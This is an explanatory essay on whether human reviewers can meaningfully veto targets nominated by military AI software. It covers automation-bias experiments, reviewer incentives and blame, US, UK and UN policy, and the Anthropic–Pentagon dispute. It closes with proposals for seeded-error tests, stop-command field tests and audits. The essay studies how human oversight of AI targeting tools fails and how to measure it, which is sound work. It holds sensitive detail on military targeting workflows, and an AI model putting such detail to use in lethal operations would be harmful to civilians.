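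"Overtrust" is a fair word for this in hindsight, but the participants were in a difficult position. They could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, and nobody told them after each trial who had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. If they sincerely believed this, it was sensible to defer to the robot. Their mistake was rating it so highly when it disagreed with them half the time.

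Participants' initial confidence mattered a great deal. In the first experiment, those who held out against the robot had begun with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, and those who gave in had begun at 49. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that showed its answer in a text box, so an army won't solve the problem by choosing a plainer machine.

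Encouragingly, participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the robot had more trouble talking them into an attack than out of one. Still, it changed their minds often enough to make the average participant much worse at the task. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have trusted a confident human stranger less.

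The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites against simple approval is much older, from the early 2000s. Cummings and Guerlain describe it in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. They were helping to design controls for a missile that an operator could redirect in flight. They gave 64 engineering students about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz, then asked them to use a paper chart of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with a computer's recommendation on the chart and once without.

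The recommendation made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Half of them received a wrong recommendation because the computer could not take a piece of intelligence into account, and they made significantly more errors than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 40 times if the recommendation had no effect).

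This is weak support for Sharkey's view that a person's approval is an inadequate safeguard. Each student made only one decision with the computer's help, on paper, and it was about which missile to use, not whether the target was lawful. The design is still instructive, however. Cummings and Guerlain had software work out which missiles could reach a target, because that task is tedious and has a definite answer. They left the choice among those missiles to the operator, with no recommendation. A similar system for the mill could collect the intercepted call, the informant's report and the truck's route without labelling the cargo.

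### Newer trials with military participants

Researchers have recently begun to test military personnel on tasks closer to targeting. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Australian officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 short film clips of a person holding a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried text labels like those of Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid, and some of the labels were wrong.

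In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the film was too clear for anyone to need them, so they blurred it and tried again with 27 other cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

Many of the cadets mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. For clear footage with wrong labels, the researchers' statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent when a figure in military clothing held a rifle, but at 32 per cent when the figure held the camera. Decisions were no better overall when the labels were correct. The cadets therefore usually shot the photographer because of what they saw themselves. People who ignore a machine's labels when they are wrong may be ignoring the correct ones too.

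The samples were small, especially in the blurred round. The model's estimates for that round suggested that cadets did worse with no label than with a wrong one, an odd result that looks like chance. Twenty-seven people are too few to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. An article about the project for the Australian Army Research Centre therefore calls for more research into when people do and don't believe such a tool.

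*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest study, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 participants found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion.

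In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the lawyer Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detail closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits. He complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp machine recommendations so often that it could become conventional wisdom without anyone having tested it in war.

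He has a point, and the study seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply do what the software recommends. But people's willingness to approve strikes doesn't show how well they spot wrong ones. The suspicious reviewer in the table would look sceptical in a comparison of approval rates while missing 70 of the 100 wrong nominations. The gap between software and human officers could also mean that participants trusted the officers too much. When extra detail closes the gap, it matters whether people approved more of the right strikes or more of all of them. In the civilian experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

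Shereshevsky argues that high stakes make people reluctant to rely on machines, and the Israeli results fit that. But Holbrook's participants also believed they were dealing with life and death, at least in simulation, and they deferred to the machine most of the time. Plausibly, high stakes make people want to be careful, but they can do so only if they have another basis for deciding besides the machine's answer. The Israeli personnel could refuse to approve a strike, whereas Holbrook's participants had to choose between two identifications. Refusing to fire was not a safe choice for them either, because the experimenters had told them that any enemies they spared would kill civilians.

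### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As software improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

Part of the reason is that checks are less likely to find an error when errors are rare. Suppose a small oddity, such as a truck parked at the wrong door, appears in 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 10 per cent of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, the oddity will appear in 80 wrong nominations and 90 right ones, so investigating it will reveal an error nearly half the time. If better software reduces the wrong nominations to 10, the oddity will appear in eight wrong ones and 99 right ones. A reviewer who investigates will then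 find nothing wrong about 12 times out of 13, and may well stop investigating.

As the software improves, the remaining errors also become harder to spot. Engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first, such as a bus labelled as a tank, so those left are more likely to be cases like a truck that looks right in every respect except its cargo. Reviewers also get less practice at catching errors. Someone who reviews 100 nominations a day sees ten wrong ones daily when the software is right 90 per cent of the time, but only one every ten days when it is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

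Better software can still reduce wrong attacks even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that in 1,000 nominations the old program makes 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and the new one makes 10, of which they catch three. Ten wrong attacks get through with the old program and seven with the new one. The advantage disappears if the army uses the new program's good reputation to justify enough extra nominations. With 3,000 nominations, the new program would make 30 errors and reviewers would miss 21, about twice as many as with the old program.

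*Automation*, an older laboratory study, shows that a person may add little to a fairly good machine. Participants with a decision aid were right 88.67 per cent of the time, against 83.68 per cent for those without one. The aid was itself about 88 per cent reliable, so the people using it did hardly better than if they had copied its every answer. The study also linked the aid to missed problems. When it failed to flag an event, people overlooked things they would have noticed without it. A reviewer therefore has reason to search for the clinic near the mill even when no warning appears.

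### Vigilance, fatigue and training

People who watch for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Psychologists first measured this effect in work on wartime radar operators. Reviewing nominations is more varied than watching a radar screen, but a long run of correct ones may dull attention in a similar way. The reviewer may stop opening the source files or may read them without taking anything in, and a log of clicks would reveal only the first problem.

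Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong nominations in the first half of a shift and 50 per cent in the second, and the work is spread evenly. The average is 70 per cent. Of the 100 wrong nominations in the earlier example, 30 get through:

30 ÷ 885 = 3.4 per cent

An examiner who tested this person only in the morning would expect 1.2 per cent. The person does much worse in the second half of the shift than on average. Shorter turns at the screen, with other work in between, should help, but they require more staff, and armies have the fewest people to spare when the fighting is heaviest.

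Training people to operate a system does not reliably teach them when to doubt it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The students in the Tomahawk experiment had passed a quiz on reading the chart, but wrong recommendations still misled some of them.

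The most promising training would give reviewers practice at doubting the software. They could review target nominations that it really got wrong, commit to an answer, and then learn the correct one. Holbrook's participants never received that kind of feedback, so they could go on trusting a robot whose advice was random. Training should also include plenty of correct nominations, or it will produce reviewers who reject more of them all, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need different remedies, and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

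### From the laboratory to a war

The experiments indicate that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would have been alone. People resist it better when they can check it against something they see for themselves, and they are most likely to follow it when they are unsure. These findings may well apply to a targeting cell, because they concern how people weigh advice rather than any particular weapon.

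If reviewers followed wrong nominations as often as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, about eight of every 100 wrong nominations would get through, compared with about 67 if they gave way as often as Holbrook's online participants. These rates differ by a factor of eight even though both experiments used simple tasks that took minutes, so neither is a sound basis for planning a war.

The figure could be higher or lower in combat. A reviewer who knows that real people may die might check more carefully than a student would, but exhaustion, fear for friends near the front and orders to clear the list by noon could make the same reviewer less careful. Volunteers also know that researchers are watching, which tends to make people more careful. Half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. Software that an army uses should be right much more often, and the evidence on accuracy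 suggests that this would make reviewers less watchful.

Laboratory studies also test individuals, so they can miss errors that result from military orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from a decision higher up and not from any individual's bias. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds checking that a target was a man may have been capable of finding mistakes that his superiors had not asked him to look for. To learn how well its reviewers do under its own orders, an army would have to insert known errors into an ordinary shift and count how many they stop.

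## Responsibility, written rules and tests of whether the veto works

A reviewer who spots an error still has to decide whether to act on it, and refusing a strike can be riskier for the reviewer than approving one.

### What a refusal costs the reviewer

Suppose the reviewer refuses the strike on the truck, and that night its rockets hit a barracks. The log shows only the reviewer's name beside the refusal, along with a confidence score of 94 per cent. If the reviewer approves the strike and the truck turns out to have carried flour, the blame is shared, because software nominated the truck, an analyst passed on the label, and the harm estimate was within limits. The army may well count the strike as a success without anyone searching the wreckage.

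Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that the nomination is wrong. Let A be the personal cost of approving a wrong target, and R the personal cost of refusing a right one. A reviewer who cared only about their career would refuse when pA is greater than (1 − p)R, or:

p > R ÷ (A + R)

If R is 10 and A is 2, the threshold is 83 per cent, so this reviewer would approve a strike on a truck they thought was 80 per cent likely to be carrying flour. An army that considers a wrong attack four times as bad as a missed one should want the reviewer to refuse whenever the probability of error is above 20 per cent. Few reviewers are that cynical, but the same pressure can affect an honest one who is tired and unsure.

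There is some evidence of this pressure outside the calculation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and his superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log. The US Navy gave the captain of the *Vincennes* a medal for his period in command, during which the ship shot down the Iranian airliner. In a 2021 experiment on medical negligence by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. When an AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it.

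Fear of blame can also make reviewers refuse too many targets. This may happen in a unit that has just been through an inquiry like the one after the second Patriot shootdown, when an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. An army could find out whether its reviewers are under more pressure to approve or to refuse by comparing the appraisals of people who refused targets with those of people who approved them.

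### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame for a failure they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also faulted their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. A targeting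 screen that shows "cancelled" when the stop command has only been sent would have the same flaw as the panel light.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct nominations similarly has little practice at catching a wrong one.

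Approving can be the safe choice for a reviewer from day to day, even though the reviewer can also become the crumple zone and take all the blame for a wrong strike. Usually nobody investigates a wrong strike, or an inquiry spreads the blame so widely that little of it reaches the reviewer. But when a strike becomes a public scandal, the army needs somebody to hold responsible, and the reviewer's name is in the log.

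Elish's idea should not be used to excuse carelessness. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety management, but they also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some of the blame. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, was the only one to face criminal punishment.

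### Who should answer for the flour truck

Responsibility should be divided according to the choices each person controlled. Designers choose what the screen shows first, how the software handles missing data and what happens when nobody answers. If the screen displays "no conflict found" when nobody has checked, the designers should answer for that, along with the officials who accepted the product. Commanders decide how many nominations each reviewer handles and how much evidence an attack needs. If a reviewer had 20 seconds and 60 more targets waiting, most of the responsibility belongs to the commander. Reviewers should answer for the checks they had the time, information and authority to make. A reviewer who had half an hour and never opened the informant's report of seeing flour is responsible for missing it.

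The law only partly follows this division. Commanders can be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to act. But a reviewer who honestly believes a wrong label has usually committed no crime, so there may be no crime for which the commander could be liable. In American courts, a supplier can be shielded from liability if it built equipment to specifications the government approved and warned the government of known dangers.

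Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, In den Bosch, said that some people want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in humanitarian law, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, according to ThePrint. Even without new rules, a state is responsible for what its forces do with faulty software, and could owe the baker's family compensation when no court can convict anyone.

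The veto therefore has three requirements. *Protected refusal* means that an honest refusal cannot count against a reviewer's appraisal, posting or promotion, even if the truck did carry rockets. The reviewer needs a way to report retaliation to someone outside the unit, since the commander who wanted the strike may also write the appraisal. An honest approval after proper checks deserves the same protection, or the reviewer will still take the blame for the system's failures.

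There must also be no approval quotas, including informal ones such as a league table of targets approved per shift. Commanders should plan the workload by adding reviewers or deferring nominations. A quota for refusals would be no better, because it would reward a suspicious reviewer as much as an attentive one.

*Named authority* means everyone knows before the shift starts who can stop an attack and who, if anyone, can overrule them. The person who overrules a refusal should have to sign for it and record what new evidence justified it. If a captain refuses the strike on the truck and a colonel orders it anyway, the colonel's name goes on the decision.

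### What American policy requires

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (reissued in 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In 2018, the American government told other states that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

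The directive is more specific about design, requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status and that gives clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

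The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows autonomous weapons, subject to review by senior officials before development and again before use. An official may therefore have exercised judgement months before an attack, when nobody knew who would be near the target. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and vehicles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

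The termination clause has a similar limit. It would stop a drone from flying into the next town in search of trucks. But if a bus pulls up beside the truck within the permitted area and time, the clause does not require the drone to turn away, and the attacker has to rely on the Article 57 duty to cancel.

Another gap is that the directive governs weapons, so decision-support software such as Maven falls largely outside it. Its sensible rules for interfaces therefore do not apply to many of the screens reviewers use.

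In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define the American standard more fully in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association describes a framework that would require:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
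- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The records would help most with responsibility. If the system kept the logic that turned "probable munitions transport" into a target, investigators could tell whether the designers, the commander or the reviewer had failed. The repository could show that ten units had all seen the same fault. But it would depend on people admitting mistakes, so reviewers would need protection similar to that of American pilots, who generally avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA.

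The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and banned its use outright only for decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and also drew on work by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff proposed design and safety requirements in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

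None of this had become law by 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text of that date, was still a bill awaiting passage. The committee's requirements will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them, and negotiations between the two chambers often change or remove committee language.

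Even if they pass, the phrase "methods for intervention or termination" could describe either an approval gate or a veto window. An engineer could meet that wording with a system that has a stop button but attacks if the operator doesn't respond within ten seconds.

### British policy and the talks in Geneva

The British government's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervising in real time, or people setting the system's operating limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy therefore does not require a person to approve every attack. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, adds procedures for managing the risks of military AI and makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for them.

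These procedures will matter more as Britain builds its "digital targeting web", a network to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government's 2025 defence review promised it for 2027. A senior officer responsible for AI across a whole organisation can insist on tests but cannot be the named authority for the truck.

An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, has spent years drafting international rules. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would bar states from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), highlights a ban on using autonomous weapons where the attacker cannot anticipate and limit their effects, along with requirements for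 predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft's recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but added that responsibility means little without meaningful human control. This is the crumple-zone problem again, because a rule that a person must always be responsible does not ensure that the person could have prevented the mistake.

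Governments disagree about what the draft's wording would require of them. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, the wording would not rule out a drone that nobody can recall.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations, governments agreed to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Under the compromise, the rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

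The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, who founded an international-law advocacy group, as calling the decision to hold more talks "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. For now, an army that wants a meaningful veto cannot wait for the talks to define one. Even a binding agreement in 2028 would apply only to the states that accepted it. The draft also covers only autonomous weapons, so it would do little to help a reviewer who has 20 seconds to approve a nomination from decision-support software.

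### A supplier's limits and a government's limits

A company can try to fill gaps in the law by contract. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about whether it should be able to do so. According to Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* (2026), Anthropic would let its Claude models help the United States fight wars, but not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. When the two could not agree, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors.

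The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, unlike company executives, answer to voters and courts for how they fight, and that an army would struggle to plan around a supplier that might withhold a tool during a war. The argument for Anthropic is that a manufacturer knows where its product is unreliable and should be free to refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. "Every lawful use" is also a loose limit when the law does not explicitly require a person to approve an attack.

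The courts have split over the treatment of the company, not over how much human control a weapon needs. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". She left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that a customer can reject a supplier's terms, but the government cannot use unrelated powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them.

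On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result and upheld the designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

Whichever side prevails, a supplier's terms are a poor basis for the veto. They cover one product, and the Pentagon can replace it with a model whose maker sets fewer conditions. Anthropic's condition also concerned weapons that kill without human involvement. In the Iran war, Maven used Claude and people formally approved the targets, so the condition could be met even if those people had no time to check anything.

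### Seeding errors in an ordinary shift

A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of wrong nominations and one who catches 90 per cent can both satisfy a rule that requires human judgement. To tell them apart, an army needs a seeded error test, in which it adds nominations it knows are wrong to the reviewers' work and measures how many each reviewer stops.

Airports already use a similar test. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. For targeting, testers could take a real nomination for a truck carrying munitions and replace the intercepted call with one about flour. They could also pair a new photograph with an outdated entry identifying the site as a depot, or include two reports that rely on the same informant. Some cases should include a change after approval, such as a bus arriving, to test whether the reviewer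 keeps watching.

Every seeded error needs evidence that the reviewer could find, though not always on the first screen. If the reviewer has no way to learn that the crates hold flour, a miss is evidence about the quality of the intelligence rather than the reviewer. Testers should sometimes put the evidence in a file that takes three clicks to reach, and sometimes have someone play the baker and answer when the reviewer calls.

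No seeded nomination may reach a weapon, because the test could then kill someone. The system should intercept it as soon as the reviewer presses "Approve", and a separate lock at the launcher should reject it if that fails. Testers should try both safeguards with disarmed weapons before they use seeded nominations on a live network.

The test also needs correct nominations whose answers the testers know, so that they can count false refusals. They should assign the time available at random, since commanders might otherwise give the difficult cases more time and make long reviews look worse than they are. The results might look like these invented figures:

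| Time available | Wrong nominations caught | Right nominations refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 2 minutes | 27 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| 10 minutes | 51 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 30 minutes | 54 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The largest gain comes between two and ten minutes, which makes sense if reading the grounds, listening to the call and phoning the baker take eight and a half minutes. At two minutes, reviewers doubt more nominations, both right and wrong, but don't have time to resolve their doubts. Allowing thirty minutes instead of ten triples the staff time and catches only three more errors, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten minutes is therefore a good choice for an army short of reviewers.

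Seeded errors must also be rare. At West Point, half of the advice was wrong, and reviewers who saw errors that often on a shift would soon distrust all the advice. If the software is normally wrong in one of every 50 nominations, seeded errors should not be much more frequent than that.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors. It would be tempting to report a miss rate of zero, but a team that sometimes misses errors could have had a good run. If the true miss rate is m and each case is independent, the probability of no misses in 60 is (1 − m)^60. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

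m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A perfect score in 60 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate as high as about 5 per cent. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, the testers would need 299 cases without a miss. With one miss in 60, the upper limit rises to nearly 8 per cent.

The limit applies to the conditions of the test. If the 60 cases are split equally between day, evening and night shifts, a perfect score on the 20 night cases is compatible with a 14 per cent miss rate at night. If 12 reviewers see five cases each, a reviewer who catches all five could still miss 45 per cent of errors in the long run. Sixty cases can provide useful evidence about a team, but they are too few to certify each member.

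The test is slow when errors are rare. With one seeded error in every 50 nominations, reviewers have to work through 3,000 nominations to encounter 60 errors. A team of nine, working six hours a day and spending half an hour on each nomination, would need about four weeks. Testing four different time limits, with 60 errors for each, would require 12,000 nominations. An army could save time by seeding errors more often, but it would then be testing reviewers who are more alert than usual.

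### Review times, stop commands and audits

Seeded tests take weeks, but an army can measure review times every day. It should look at the whole distribution, because an average can hide very short reviews. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of nine nominations and 47 minutes on the tenth, the average is five minutes, well above the proposed five-second minimum, even though nine targets were left almost unexamined.

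A more useful figure is the share of approvals that took less time than the required checks. If those checks take eight and a half minutes and 70 per cent of approvals took less than one, either the checks or the workload is at fault. The army should plot review times against the time of day and the length of the queue. If reviews shrink from ten minutes to one whenever 50 nominations are waiting, the commander has found the queue length at which induced time pressure begins. A long review proves less than a short one, since the reviewer might have taken a break.

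The stop command needs a field test. Crews would fly disarmed weapons on a range while other crews jam the link, and a computer would trigger stop commands at random moments. A weapon passes only if it turns away in time, so a command that arrives too late counts as a failure. The testers should vary the strength of the jamming, the distance and the terrain, and check separately that the weapon diverts when it loses the link completely.

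They also have to report the result by stage of flight. Suppose stops succeed 98 per cent of the time in the first three-quarters of the flight and 20 per cent in the last quarter, with stops spread evenly. The average is 78.5 per cent, which is far too optimistic for a bus that arrives late. The chance of preventing a wrong strike after launch also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer notices 90 per cent of such changes and the stop works 70 per cent of the time, the veto prevents:

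0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent

Training could raise the 63 per cent to 70 at best, while a link that worked 95 per cent of the time would raise it to about 86. In this case, the money should go to the radio rather than to training.

Audits can find errors that testers did not think of. Auditors who played no part in the attacks would choose approved cases at random and try to find out what the weapon hit. Relying on complaints would miss strikes where no one was left to complain or no one knew where to send a complaint. Suppose auditors check 200 approvals and find 160 right targets and ten wrong ones, but cannot settle the other 30. The share of wrong targets is then between 5 and 20 per cent, though an army that counts unsettled cases as successes will report 5 per cent.

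Auditors need to examine refusals as well. Some will have spared a civilian and others will have let a rocket crew escape, and commanders who hear only about the escapes will conclude that refusals are a nuisance. Auditors should also trace what happened to the refused targets. If another reviewer later approved half of them without new evidence, refusals have little effect, however good the first reviewer's judgement was. Comparing the later careers of people who refused often with those of their colleagues would show whether people who refuse are protected in practice.

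### What the tests leave out and who should run them

Tests cannot easily reproduce some conditions of war. Reviewers in an exercise, like volunteers in a laboratory, know that nobody will die. Testers can seed only the errors they can imagine, so a team that never thought to put a school inside an old military boundary would not have tested for a case like Minab. Enemies also adapt, for instance by jamming frequencies that the testers did not jam or by building decoys that exploit patterns in the software's behavior.

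Putting seeded errors into wartime shifts would fix part of this, but it takes reviewers away from real nominations. Sixty cases at ten minutes each take ten hours, and the correct nominations needed for comparison take more. That seems acceptable over several weeks, though a commander in the middle of an offensive is unlikely to agree.

Secrecy also makes the veto hard to test. Outside experts can rarely see the intercepted calls and informants' reports behind a nomination, so they cannot judge whether a reviewer should have caught an error. People with access to this evidence often belong to the organisation being tested, so the army can publish good results while classifying bad ones.

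Neither the supplier nor the commander whose reviewers are under test should run the programme, as both would like a high score. The testers need security clearance, technical skill, a budget that the commander cannot cut and the power to choose cases without warning. An obvious candidate in the United States is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is outside the individual armed services and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The Senate text would require the office to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Seeded tests need people who can spend weeks inside a targeting cell, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

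Countries without such an office could give the job to a national auditor whose staff have security clearance, or to a team from an ally. Groups that monitor civilian harm can help with audits even without clearance, because they often know who lived in a building or what a truck was carrying. The testers could publish catch rates, false refusals and unsettled cases for each time limit without naming a source or a target. An enemy might learn from those figures that hurried reviewers make more mistakes, but it could probably have guessed that without them.
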